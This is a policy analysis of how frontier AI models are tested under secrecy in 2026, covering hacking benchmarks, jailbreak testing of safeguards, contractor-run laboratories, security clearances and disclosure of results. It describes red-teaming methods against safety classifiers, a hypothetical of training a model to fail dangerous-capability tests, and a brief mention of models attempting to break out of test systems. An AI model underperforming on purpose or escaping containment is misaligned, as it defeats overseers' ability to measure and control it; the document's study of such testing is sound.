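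Developers, universities and government testers published or described a lot of evidence about models' hacking ability in 2026. OpenAI reported that Sol, the strongest version of GPT-5.6, was competitive with Mythos Preview on ExploitBench, a public test of exploiting software flaws, while producing about a third as much text. OpenAI also tested GPT-5.6 on ExploitGym, a benchmark that researchers at the University of California, Berkeley created with OpenAI and other leading developers. All three versions of GPT-5.6 did better on ExploitGym when they had more time to reason.

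OpenAI ran a more realistic test on the web browsers Chromium and Firefox. Sol found bugs and some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working attack on its own. OpenAI used this result to justify placing the model below its "Critical" level for hacking. However, a skilled attacker could use those building blocks to complete an attack. OpenAI acknowledges that such thresholds cannot account for every way of combining a model with other tools.

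The Amazon report on Fable led Anthropic to give the same problems to other models, as described in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Several weaker models found the same flaws as Fable. All eight of the other models could reproduce the one working exploit, including Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. This is good evidence that the bypass gave attackers little they couldn't already get. But Anthropic ran the comparison when it badly wanted Fable back on sale, so an independent repeat would be useful.

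More outsiders take part in testing safeguards. Before Fable's launch, the US government, UK AISI, several private organisations and Anthropic's own staff together spent thousands of hours trying to defeat its protections. None found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of harmful hacking help. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic says CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

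OpenAI's automated attempts to find universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 used computing time equivalent to more than 700,000 hours on a single A100 chip, or about 80 years. This figure does not measure how often the attacks succeeded.

| Evaluation | Who ran it | Main public finding |
|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol competitive with Mythos Preview, with about a third of the output |
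| Browser tests | OpenAI | Bugs and partial exploits, no complete attack without human help |
| Comparison after the Amazon report | Anthropic | Eight of eight other models reproduced the exploit |
| Tests of Fable's safeguards before launch | US government, UK AISI, private testers and Anthropic | No universal jailbreak in thousands of hours |

Private organisations can clearly do this kind of work, and one of them, Amazon, found the problem that prompted the government to act. It is harder to determine what these tests miss.

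### What secret information could add

Public benchmarks often use old security flaws that have already been described and repaired. A model may have read the descriptions during training, in which case the test partly measures memory. The NSA could use unpublished flaws, which a model would need skill to find.

However, private testers can get some of the same benefit by asking a model to search current software for new flaws, as OpenAI did with the browsers. A benchmark built on unpublished flaws also leaves the software's users exposed, because each flaw is a good test question only until it is repaired. The same executive order creates a clearinghouse, with the NSA as a participant, to find flaws and distribute repairs, and the agency would be working against that effort if it kept its best discoveries for the benchmark.

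Real target systems are harder for outsiders to imitate. A private evaluator can build a convincing copy of an ordinary company's network but does not know how the military has arranged its own. To test whether a model could break into a particular command system, officials need an accurate copy of that system, and the copy is as sensitive as the original. This applies less to power stations, banks and hospitals, because private companies run many of them and could give an evaluator access under contract.

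Knowing adversaries' tools matters mainly for setting the threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model can turn a newly found flaw into a working attack in two days, and that a person with public tools needs 20. A criminal group using public tools would save 18 days, but a foreign intelligence service with a secret tool that takes three days would save only one. An outside evaluator can measure how long the model and the public tools take, but only an agency that had learned about the secret tool would know how long that one takes. The NSA claims similar knowledge when it cites its "extensive threat insights".

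Anthropic has proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks that begins with the same comparison. It measures how far the jailbreak takes a user beyond existing tools, then how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort an attack would still require, and how easily others could discover the technique. Outsiders could apply most of this scale with public information, but intelligence would improve the first rating when the likely attacker is a government.

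The escapes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in July suggest another possible advantage. A classified network with no internet connection is a sensible place to test a model that may try to break out, though any careful company can get the same advantage by disconnecting its own test system.

VandeHei describes the NSA as the only federal agency with the skill and staff to red team the best models. That claim is too broad, since CAISI tested Fable's safeguards and has completed dozens of evaluations, but it may be true of the most sensitive tests.

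### Why developers cannot easily train on a secret test

If a test's questions leak into training data, a model can end up on the wrong side of the threshold. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, the threshold is 50, and a model can really solve 40% of tasks like these. If it has memorised the solutions to 20 of them, its expected score is

20 + (0.4 × 80) = 52

and it crosses the threshold although its real ability is well below it.

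A developer could also gain from a low score on a test of dangerous abilities. If it knew 20 of the questions, it could train its model to fail them. A model that can really solve 55% of such tasks would then score about 44 (0.55 × 80) and avoid the label. There is no public evidence that any developer has done this, but test designers should account for the possibility when a high score has drawbacks for the developer. Keeping the tasks secret makes both kinds of error less likely.

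Test questions can be kept from developers without being classified. In July 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a civilian agency, introduced a platform that grades models on data it does not share with developers (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). Classification adds background checks on staff and criminal penalties for leaks. These protections are more useful if the questions contain flaws that can still be exploited or military network plans than if they are ordinary puzzles.

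If the model runs on the developer's own servers, the developer can record the tasks sent to it and train the next version on them. This is one reason the agency and a developer reluctant to hand over its weights can mean such different things by "access".

### Secrets that begin in private laboratories

In the encryption episode that became public in December 2026, the companies had the sensitive knowledge first, whereas the argument for a classified test has so far assumed that only the government has such knowledge.

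VandeHei reports that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google had been telling the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress in mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause this work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal it. It is unclear whether all three companies paused it.

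On 5 December OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that their researchers had independently discovered mathematical weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. They said the discoveries posed no immediate threat and did not affect the newer standards designed to withstand quantum computers. The companies announced no pause, but they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping others develop new attacks.

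The companies therefore produced knowledge that the NSA considered sensitive, without any classified test. They recognised its sensitivity, decided who internally could see it, and chose to report it to the NSA, which is how the agency learned of it. The "born secret" doctrine covers only nuclear information, and ordinary classification would not normally apply to the work unless the companies did it for the government.

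Two companies found weaknesses independently, which also limits what secrecy can achieve. If two groups with similar models can make such discoveries within months of each other, a third may do so too, perhaps in another country. Keeping the details private can give defenders time to replace vulnerable systems, but probably not much.

The NSA still contributed by issuing a public warning sooner than the companies had expected, followed by guidance on moving to newer encryption. All three companies welcomed this. The agency also knows which government systems depend on the older methods and may know what foreign codebreakers can already do. Such knowledge of targets and adversaries is also its advantage in testing models.

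A benchmark of software flaws would probably have missed this danger, because finding a flaw in a program takes different skills from finding a mathematical weakness in encryption. The NSA could add mathematical problems to its test, and some of the best might come from its own unpublished research. But a private laboratory can also check a claimed break without a secret answer key, by using the method to decode a message it has encrypted itself.

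## Whether cleared private organisations can do the work

Private contractors run the laboratories that design US nuclear weapons. People who are not government employees therefore do much of the secret work, even in the field where the state's claim to do it itself looks strongest.

### How contractors run the weapons laboratories

The arrangement began with the wartime project to build an atomic bomb, when the Army Corps of Engineers used contracts with outside organisations to attract and keep scientists. Congress wrote the model into the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, according to NNSA's *System of Management and Operating Contracts*, and NNSA still uses it at all eight of its laboratories, plants and other sites. The Department of Energy's *DOE/NNSA Site Facility Management Contracts* (2026) names the operators as of July 2026:

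| Laboratory | Operating company | Who is behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Triad National Security | Battelle Memorial Institute, University of California, Texas A&M University |
| Livermore | Lawrence Livermore National Security | Bechtel National, University of California, Babcock & Wilcox, Amentum |
| Sandia | National Technology and Engineering Solutions of Sandia | Honeywell International |

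The department classes all three laboratories as FFRDCs, the privately run centres that work mainly for a government sponsor.

The government owns the sites and can replace the company in charge. NNSA gave Triad the Los Alamos contract in 2018 after cancelling the previous operator's contract over a series of safety and management failures. Exchange Monitor reported that the old contract had options to extend it into 2026. However, the University of California was a main partner in the old operator and is also part of Triad, which suggests few organisations can do this job.

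NNSA also sets Triad's objectives and grades the results. The agency's *LANL FY 2025 Performance Evaluation Report* (2026) measures a year of Triad's work against criteria that NNSA set in a plan, and the contract ties part of the company's fee to its performance.

Classification works in a similar way. Trained laboratory employees can mark documents by following the Energy Department's guides, but the department's director of classification decides whether a new kind of nuclear information is secret. A Los Alamos scientist who sees something unexpected in a model's answer can lock the transcript away but can't declare it unclassified.

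Final decisions stay with officials too, since federal procurement rules forbid agencies from contracting out "inherently governmental" functions. Contractors can still give unwelcome advice. Every year the directors of the three laboratories, who work for the contractors, assess the safety and reliability of the nuclear stockpile. The law requires the Secretaries of Energy and Defense to pass those assessments to the President unaltered. A similar rule for AI would let a laboratory tell the White House that an agency's benchmark was poor without agreeing the wording with that agency.

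The laboratories show that testers don't have to be civil servants. They are weaker evidence that an ordinary audit firm could take over, because a firm that sells audits to AI developers lacks the laboratories' roughly 80 years of work on the same secret subject and their steady funding, most of which comes from the government.

### The proposal for outside assessors

In October 2026 the Federation of American Scientists published a plan by Mingyan Liu to give privately run centres a formal role in the NSA's testing programme. Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the NSA's director both sets the standard for a covered frontier model and decides which models meet it, and that nobody outside the process has both the expertise and the position to catch an error.

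IAPS, an AI policy institute, explains that the order requires consultation with other officials on both the threshold and the choice of models, so the director has slightly less freedom than the objection implies. But consultation is a weak check, because officials can give advice without rerunning a test.

Liu's remedy is for the Defense Department to designate qualified FFRDCs as third-party assessors. She names four candidates:

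- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses
- MIT's Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute.

All four organisations have worked on AI and cybersecurity, and they already have secure buildings and technical staff. Their sponsorship agreements restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers whose models they would assess. Cleared federal agencies would still make the final decision.

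Separately, Liu wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for choosing the "trusted partners" who get covered models early. The criteria would be based on what each organisation does.

Liu compares the division of labour to that in FedRAMP, the federal programme that approves cloud services for government use. Outside assessors examine a cloud service, and the government decides whether to authorise it. But under FedRAMP the cloud providers hire and pay the assessors, as Mondaq's *FedRAMP Issues Final Proposed Changes to Cloud Authorization Process* explains, whereas Liu chose FFRDCs partly to avoid that kind of financial dependence. Her plan is closer to how NNSA uses its laboratories.

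Liu describes the centres as assessors of "evaluation standards" but also refers to the developers whose models they would assess. Assessing a model and assessing a standard can reveal different mistakes. A centre that reruns the NSA's benchmark on a model can find a grading error. But if the benchmark leaves out attacks on power-grid equipment, someone would have to review the benchmark itself to notice, because a rerun would leave them out too.

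She admits that an extra assessor takes time and resources, but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have Defense Department contracts. The time could still be a problem, because a ten-day outside assessment would use a third of the government's 30 days with a covered model. Reviewing the benchmark is the less burdensome half of the plan, and probably the more valuable one, because a centre could finish the review before the next model arrived, without delaying any release.

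### Whether a defence-funded centre is independent of the NSA

A centre that the Defense Department funds is not fully independent of the NSA, which is part of the department. How much that matters depends on the centre. The NSA sponsors the Center for Communications and Computing, which has long done mathematical research for the agency. That centre may understand the benchmark better than anyone outside government, but it is a poor choice to judge its sponsor's work.

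The Defense Department's research and engineering office sponsors the other three centres. Their staff have more room to disagree with the NSA, although the same cabinet secretary oversees both the office and the agency. Liu counts the centres' existing working relationships with the benchmarking agencies as a qualification. These relationships save time, but a centre that hopes for another NSA project also has a reason to soften its criticism.

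The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an alternative under a different department, a new federally funded research and development centre (FFRDC) for Commerce that would measure and evaluate AI models. It could recruit from the same pools as industry. But the proposal would also have the laboratory help American companies remain the world's trusted source of AI, and an assessor with that task might hesitate before publishing bad news about one of them.

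Sandia or Livermore could also do the work. Both already have cleared staff and classified computers, and they answer to the Energy Department. They do some work for defence agencies, so the separation would be imperfect, but the NSA could not cancel their main contracts. No arrangement of this kind would make an assessor independent of the US government, but the government could make one mostly independent of the NSA by choosing a sponsor outside the Defense Department and letting the assessor report disagreements directly to the White House.

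### How a commercial evaluator would get a clearance

A commercial evaluator would need its own facility clearance. Most companies deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees contractors on an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts, according to Congress's audit office, GAO. An evaluator working for NNSA would probably deal with the Energy Department, which runs a separate system.

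The evaluator's sponsor can start the clearance process while the evaluator is still bidding for the work, according to eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*. Triad, as a cleared contractor, could sponsor an AI testing firm it wanted as a subcontractor. The sponsor must show that the firm has a real need for access to classified information, and Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance* lists the lack of an obvious need among the top reasons for rejection. A sponsor would struggle to show this need for a firm that mostly asks chatbots unclassified questions.

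The company then has 20 days to send its ownership and governance documents, and until day 45 to submit fingerprints and requests for background investigations of its senior people. DCSA handles roughly 1,500 to 1,700 packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete, often because the company sent a chart of its staff instead of a chart of its owners.

#### Ownership

Only a company organised and located in the United States can qualify, so a British evaluator would have to set up an American company. DCSA also checks for foreign ownership, control or influence. Jones warns that a silent investor with a veto on the board counts as one of the company's key managers, which could matter to an evaluator with foreign venture capital. The agency can negotiate measures that limit a foreign investor's influence. Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics* adds that some companies set up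 a subsidiary that works only for the US government.

Foreign ownership is a bigger obstacle for the most sensitive tests. According to the Information Security Oversight Office, some foreign-owned firms can get access to Restricted Data, communications security material or compartmented intelligence only if the agency that controls the information separately agrees. Nuclear tests need Restricted Data, and tests of hacking ability might need communications security material and compartmented intelligence.

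The review covers foreign influence, not commercial conflicts of interest, so an evaluator could pass it even if an American AI developer owned 40% of its shares. The public therefore cannot infer from a clearance whether the evaluator is independent of the companies it tests.

#### People

The senior manager, the security officer and the official responsible for insider threats all need clearances, and so does every tester who will see classified information. In early fiscal 2026, vetting took 227 days for Top Secret and 156 for Secret, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). These figures cover industry staff and leave out the slowest tenth of cases.

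Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and its second successor, Fable 5.2, 153 days later on 9 November. A tester who applied for a Top Secret clearance on the day Fable 5 came out would typically still have been waiting when Fable 5.2 was released. Agencies therefore can't recruit uncleared testers for a particular model. They would have to sponsor a group of evaluators in advance and keep them cleared between tests, or hire people who already hold clearances.

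#### Rooms and costs

The government charges no fee for a facility clearance, but the company pays to meet the security rules. A cleared company also needs separate approval to store classified material. Secure rooms cost from $50 to more than $1,000 per square foot on top of normal construction, according to ClearanceJobs. For a 1,000-square-foot room, enough for a small team, that adds from $50,000 to more than $1 million.

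Many contractors avoid this expense by working in someone else's secure rooms. Jones cites GAO's finding that about 5,000 cleared facilities, 40% of those in the programme, hold no classified material on site. In September 2026 the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department, announced about 50 mobile secure rooms for companies that lack their own. Firms that use them still need a facility clearance (Holland & Knight, 2026). Graders could work in a mobile room while the model ran on approved computers elsewhere, such as the commercial cloud NNSA used.

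#### How long it all takes

The queue for facility clearances has shortened. Jones reports 247 pending cases in fiscal 2025, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts. The Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, has a plan that could help further. It intends to sponsor startups for facility clearances and hold them for more than a year, according to DefenseScoop's *DIU moves to prototype new contract model that will fast-track security clearances* (2026). A DCSA official said at the same event that the agency had cut the time for such companies by a factor of five to six, mainly by doing the steps in parallel. DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance, so that reduction can't be converted into weeks.

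These schemes serve companies with technology the military wants to buy, so an AI evaluator might not qualify. But they show that much of the delay comes from procedure, which the government can change when it wants a company's help.

Clearing more firms also gives spies more targets. GAO reports that foreign entities try to obtain classified information and technology from industry thousands of times a year. DCSA reaches only about 49% of the 9,370 facilities that need an annual assessment, according to Jones, and its officials told GAO that they find 1.5 to 2.5 times more vulnerabilities for each year a review is delayed. A few centres are easier to protect than a competitive market of small evaluators, which is a good reason to prefer FFRDCs for the most dangerous secrets.

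#### Who does it already

Outsiders can't easily tell which commercial evaluators hold clearances, partly because companies aren't allowed to advertise them. The best-documented contractors are the national laboratories that worked on the nuclear classifier. Amazon Web Services hosts a model, which is different from testing it, and Scale AI wrote private chemistry questions, which doesn't require a clearance. Cleared commercial testing of frontier models may be more common than the public record suggests, but no detailed example is public yet.

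### What the NSA gave up in product testing

The NSA has handed similar work to private organisations before. In the 1980s its own staff evaluated commercial operating systems and other products that agencies wanted to use for sensitive information. The reviews were slow, and a product could be out of date by the time it passed.

Commercial laboratories took over product testing in the late 1990s. A vendor chooses and pays a NIST-accredited laboratory. The NSA runs the programme, the National Information Assurance Partnership, which approves the requirements for each type of product, such as a firewall or a mobile phone, reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum NSPM 12* requires agencies that own or operate national security systems to comply with a government committee's directives and standards rather than set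 their own rules.

The NSA kept the job of certifying high-grade encryption equipment for classified messages. Some of this equipment uses secret algorithms, which an ordinary laboratory could not test without learning them. A single weakness could also expose years of messages.

Private organisations now help to protect even classified data. The NSA's Commercial Solutions for Classified programme lets agencies protect such data with two independent layers of commercial encryption, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Commercial laboratories test the products, and the NSA approves the designs that combine them. The NSA took this approach because agencies wanted modern phones and networks sooner than custom equipment could provide them. The method of protection does not have to be secret, although the data remains as secret as before.

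The same approach might work for AI if testers could replace a classified question with an open one that gave equally reliable results. But the NSA's detailed requirements for products can last for years and leave a vendor-paid laboratory little room for leniency. Requirements for a frontier model may be out of date within months, and testers have to judge whether a new ability is dangerous, so it matters more who pays them.

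### What Britain delegates to private hackers

The British government lets private companies try to break into its own systems. The National Cyber Security Centre's (NCSC) *CHECK penetration testing* describes a scheme for central government, other public bodies and critical national infrastructure. The NCSC approves companies that then, with a customer's permission, attack its network using the tools and techniques an adversary might use. The scheme is mandatory for public-sector systems with classified data, according to a testing firm's guide, *A buyer’s guide to CHECK in 2025* (Cradduck, 2025).

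The companies agree the scope with the customer, run the test and write the report. Under its *Assured CHECK Scheme Standard* (2024), NCSC sets the method and registers each tester, who needs at least Security Check clearance and any higher clearance the customer requires. The company's contract must also let it give NCSC a copy of the report. Cradduck adds that NCSC reviews the reports and uses anonymised findings to identify national risks.

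NCSC does not explain in the standard why it shares the work this way, but the number of public bodies is a likely reason. A central team could not regularly attack every ministry, hospital and council, but it can collect the reports and notice when the same flaw appears in many places.

Two of the scheme's rules would suit AI testing especially well. If a customer insists on a test that the testing company knows will not reveal the customer's weaknesses, the company must record its advice and the customer's decision in the report. The company must also list any restrictions the customer imposed. Under the same rules, evaluators would have to report that an AI developer had given them a weaker version of its model, or only three days with it.

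The cyber security profession now judges the competence of CHECK testers, though the state still decides who may take part. In November 2024 NCSC stopped relying on approved exams and began to require professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, the profession's self-regulatory body. CREST's *CHECK Team Leader and Member requirements are changing* gives deadlines of March 2025 for team leaders and March 2026 for other testers.

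CHECK is a closer match for some AI tests than for others. Its testers learn secrets about the systems they attack, but they rely on their own skills and mostly ordinary tools. Testing whether a model can break into a copy of a military network is similar, because the network is secret but the grading method is not. To test a model's knowledge of nuclear weapons, the tester needs to know the secret answers. A good private red teamer would therefore need a weapons designer's knowledge as well as vetting, and most people with that knowledge work at the laboratories.

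CHECK companies can also spread the cost of clearances and training over many customers, whereas only a handful of developers make frontier models. A market that small might support two or three cleared evaluators, which is another argument for giving the work to existing centres.

### What the state has to keep

Of the three meanings of "state-only", the one about staffing fails, as the weapons laboratories show.

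The claim about custody is also wrong, at least in its strict form. Triad's scientists know what they have found, and a cleared company with an approved secure room can keep classified results on its own premises, though only on the government's terms. If its clearance ends, federal regulations (eCFR) require it to return the material or dispose of it as the government instructs.

The government keeps control of any test that depends on its secrets, because only it can decide who sees them, rule on whether a new result is classified, and use public authority to respond to that result. It does not need to give all of these powers to the agency that writes the test. In product testing and CHECK, the government kept control while others did most of the work. It does not control a test that an outside firm builds from its own knowledge, unless the results fall under the nuclear secrecy rules.

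For hacking tests, officials could start by having a cleared centre outside the Defense Department review the NSA's benchmark and regrade a sample of its results. Nuclear grading should probably stay at the weapons laboratories, where private employees already have the knowledge. Chemical and biological tests need the least change, because private firms already do much of the work.

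## How secret results reach developers, auditors and the public

Whether officials or contractors run a classified test, most of the engineers, auditors and insurers who need the result work outside the secure room. The public also has an interest, because it pays for the tests and bears the risk if they are flawed.

### Ways to release a result

Officials can release a result in at least five ways, and each lets the recipient check something different.

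| Route | What the recipient can check | What the recipient has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Private briefing for cleared company staff | The model's dangerous answers and the reasons for the grades, if officials show them | Whether other companies' models faced the same test |
| Pass or fail statement | That the agency reached a verdict, if the agency confirms it | How the agency reached it |
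| Summary in a system card, the document a developer publishes about a new model's tests and risks | Whether the summary fits the developer's own results | Whether the summary is fair |
| Shareable list of warning signs, like NNSA's | Whether a safeguard catches the listed signs | Whether the list is complete, and how the model did in the test |
| Public report | The method, and the scores too if the test is public | Scores on private questions |

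A briefing conveys the most information, but the people briefed can't share it with colleagues who lack security clearances. The commentary *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* points out that this includes most staff at AI laboratories. A briefed manager may therefore have to tell engineers to strengthen a filter without explaining why. The engineers can't fully check their own repair, so they have to send the model back and wait for officials to retest it.

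Publishing only pass or fail results can still reveal a secret test's threshold once there are several of them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model scoring 35% on a public hacking test passes the secret one, and a model scoring 45% fails. If the two tests measure similar skills, the secret threshold probably corresponds to a public score between 35% and 45%, and each new result narrows the range. A developer could then aim for a model that scores just below the threshold.

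Developers usually describe the government's findings in their own words in system cards and announcements. Anthropic, for example, stated that CAISI agreed Fable 5's safeguards were extraordinarily strong. This is a favourable judgement from a competent tester, but an auditor can't learn from it how weak the safeguards would have had to be for CAISI to object. An auditor can learn even less from the absence of a nuclear heading in the risk summary for Claude Mythos 5.1.

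Public reports can be far more useful. In July 2026 the British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, about a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a small company network in one of ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On average it got to step 17 of 32, while the best American models got to step 28.5 with their safeguards disabled. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attacking.

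The report also describes what the simulation left out, such as active defenders and penalties for setting off an alarm. Readers can use those details to argue that the result is too pessimistic or too optimistic. K3's score of 32% on ExploitBench is even easier to check, because the benchmark is public and another laboratory can run it.

UK AISI's trends report pools results from many models, which helps a minister see how fast the danger is growing but is little help to an auditor assessing a single model.

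### What Anthropic learned from giving officials deep access

*Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a year of work with both bodies. Their officials attacked several versions of Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which detect attempts to get past Claude's safeguards, both before and after the company released the models.

The company concluded that testers find more weaknesses when they have more access and information. It gave them versions of the model ranging from unprotected to fully protected, so they could develop an attack on an easier version and then adapt it to harder ones. A version that did not refuse requests also let them measure the model's abilities and grade its harmful answers more precisely. The company gave them the design of the safeguards, a record of known weaknesses and the detailed rules on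 forbidden requests. They could also see the classifier's scores as they worked, so they could tell whether a change had brought an attack closer to succeeding.

Anthropic also found that long collaboration revealed more complex weaknesses than a single evaluation could. The two sides were in daily contact at critical times. Anthropic still valued public bounty programmes, which bring in many varied reports, although specialist teams are better at finding subtle attacks.

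One of the government's attacks led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards instead of just blocking that attack. Its engineers could do this because they knew how the attack worked. If officials had said only that the safeguards had failed, the engineers would have had to work out the method themselves.

Anthropic wrote this account of its own partnership and had reasons to please both governments. The account does not include how many hours the testers spent or how many attacks failed. But Anthropic admits serious weaknesses in its own product, which makes the account more believable than simple praise.

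The lesson about access should also apply to classified tests and to private auditors, who seldom get this much access. Daily exchange with engineers is harder to reproduce when they lack security clearances and the grades depend on nuclear secrets.

### An auditor reads one line about a government test

Suppose a private auditor is reviewing a developer's safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a model is safe enough for its intended use. The chapter on nuclear weapons relies on the single sentence "government testing found no significant concern." That could describe a month of work by weapons scientists on a model without safeguards, or an afternoon of testing on last year's version.

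How much a clean result should reassure an auditor depends on the share of dangerous models the test would catch. Suppose the auditor's other evidence suggests a 20% chance that the model would give serious help to a weapons programme, and the government's test never fails a safe model. A clean result lowers that chance to about 2% if the test would catch 90% of dangerous models, but only to about 15% if it would catch 30%.

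To tell which kind of test it was, the auditor needs answers to basic questions, most of which officials could answer without revealing a secret.

| What the auditor needs to know | Why it matters | What officials could disclose |
|---|---|---|
| Which version they tested, and when | A newer version may be more capable | The exact version and the dates |
| Whether the safeguards were on | A refusal can hide knowledge | On, off or both |
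| How much effort they made | A short test misses rare successes | Rounded numbers of testers, hours and attempts |
| What counted as "significant" | The threshold could be very high | A description in words, without the score |
| What the test covered | A model may be weak in one field and strong in another | The broad field and the type of attacker |
| Who wrote the sentence | The developer may have paraphrased | A letter from the agency |

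The number of attempts a test needs is easy to underestimate. If K3's true success rate on the simulated attack is 10%, testers who tried three times would have a 73% chance of seeing no success. With ten tries, that chance would still be 35%. They would need 29 tries for a 95% chance of at least one success. An auditor who learns that a model "failed to complete the attack" should therefore ask how many times it tried.

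The threshold is the hardest item to disclose. Here is an invented statement that an agency might accept:

> In March, eight cleared specialists spent about 300 hours testing version 4.2 with its safeguards removed. They looked for help with nuclear weapons beyond what a trained engineer could find in open literature, and found none that would save that engineer a month or more.

This contains no question, answer or score. Officials might still object to "a month", because it partly reveals how much help they would tolerate. "Substantial time" would be safer but would give the auditor less information.

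An agency would have to report results in the same form for every model. If it gave details only when a model passed, readers would come to treat a vague statement as a sign of trouble. It would also need to decide what to publish when an unprotected model turns out to be dangerous, since that news might encourage someone to steal the weights.

The auditor should get the statement directly from the agency, much as financial auditors ask a client's bank to confirm a balance. If the agency won't answer, the auditor should give the statement little or no weight and judge the safety case on its other evidence. If that evidence does not cover nuclear weapons, the auditor should say in the published opinion that the opinion does not cover them either.

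### The reported halt to CAISI's publications

Auditors and researchers had been able to read some of CAISI's evaluations in full. On 9 June 2026, a week after Trump signed Executive Order 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, had told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while the government implemented the order. CAISI would continue testing models and working with other agencies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's report.

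According to the Journal's unnamed sources, the instruction came amid growing concern that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. A public report could plausibly add to that risk, because criminals could learn from it which model is best at a task and how well its safeguards work. Some officials objected that the order gave a new group the work CAISI was already doing. The White House told the Journal only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda.

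Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, on 26 June. He supported the NSA's role and agreed that hostile states might try to steal or sabotage American technology. But he argued that open findings help later researchers and the private organisations that also test models. He pointed out that CAISI's reports on the Chinese company DeepSeek had exposed security flaws in its models, so American businesses could avoid them. He asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside other agencies and to allow publication where possible.

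CAISI was publishing again within two weeks, at least about Chinese models. Its 21-page *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) is dated 8 July, and the joint report on Kimi K3 followed on 23 July. There is no public evidence that Budd's letter led CAISI to resume publishing. The pause may have been short, or it may have applied only to American models.

Such a rule would have some logic. Anyone can download GLM-5.2, so publishing a report on it breaks no confidence, whereas American developers give CAISI unreleased models under agreements. But the public could then read the government's criticism of foreign products and not of domestic ones. Reports on Chinese models still reveal a little about American ones, because they make comparisons. For example, CAISI found GLM-5.2's hacking ability similar to that of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

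The unit still publishes its methods. In November, under its new name CAISSI, it asked for comments on draft guidance for uplift studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the draft ("SI" means "super intelligence"). Private evaluators can use such guidance without seeing any government results.

### The unpublished framework

The June order made the NSA's benchmark and threshold secret, but not the voluntary framework, which sets the terms on which developers give the government early access to their models. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that policymakers therefore expected to read the framework. It was supposed to cover confidentiality, security, protection against untrustworthy insiders, intellectual property and the choice of "trusted partners".

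Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft before officials finished the text. On 3 August a White House official said the government would not necessarily "broadcast" something to everyone just because it was unclassified.

Staff from Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and several smaller companies met officials to go through the White House's AI framework. The White House had no plans to publish the text, and only participating companies would see the details, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies that were not invited could not find out whether the framework would cover the models they were building, and allied governments did not know whether they could qualify as trusted partners.

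Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to release the framework publicly "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported his comments and noted that it was unclear whether the reason was national security or a wish to avoid outside criticism. More than two months later, Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed basic questions that outsiders still could not answer, including whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments, which could prevent UK AISI from testing them.

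### The lawsuit over the framework

The campaign group Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August. It sued on 1 September and asked the court for a preliminary injunction. The defendants are the Commerce and Treasury departments and the White House offices for cyber and science policy (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*).

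Allen supports rigorous testing of frontier models. He objects that the executive branch now chooses which companies can release products, and which customers can use them, under a process that Congress never approved and the public cannot see. He adds that the administration has punished AI companies before, so people have no reason to assume it will apply secret rules fairly.

The government first sent 132 pages, which revealed very little. In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four things:

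- the text of the framework
- the terms for joining the order's clearinghouse for software flaws, called GOLD EAGLE
- documents that identify the trusted partners
- records of the legal authority for the framework and the clearinghouse.

The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes an agreement between the two sides that month. But on 30 October the government withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the government's index of them.

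| Record | Length | Grounds for withholding it |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July | 7 pages | National security; a law on sharing cybersecurity information; internal deliberations and legal advice |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May | 7 pages | Internal deliberations and legal advice |
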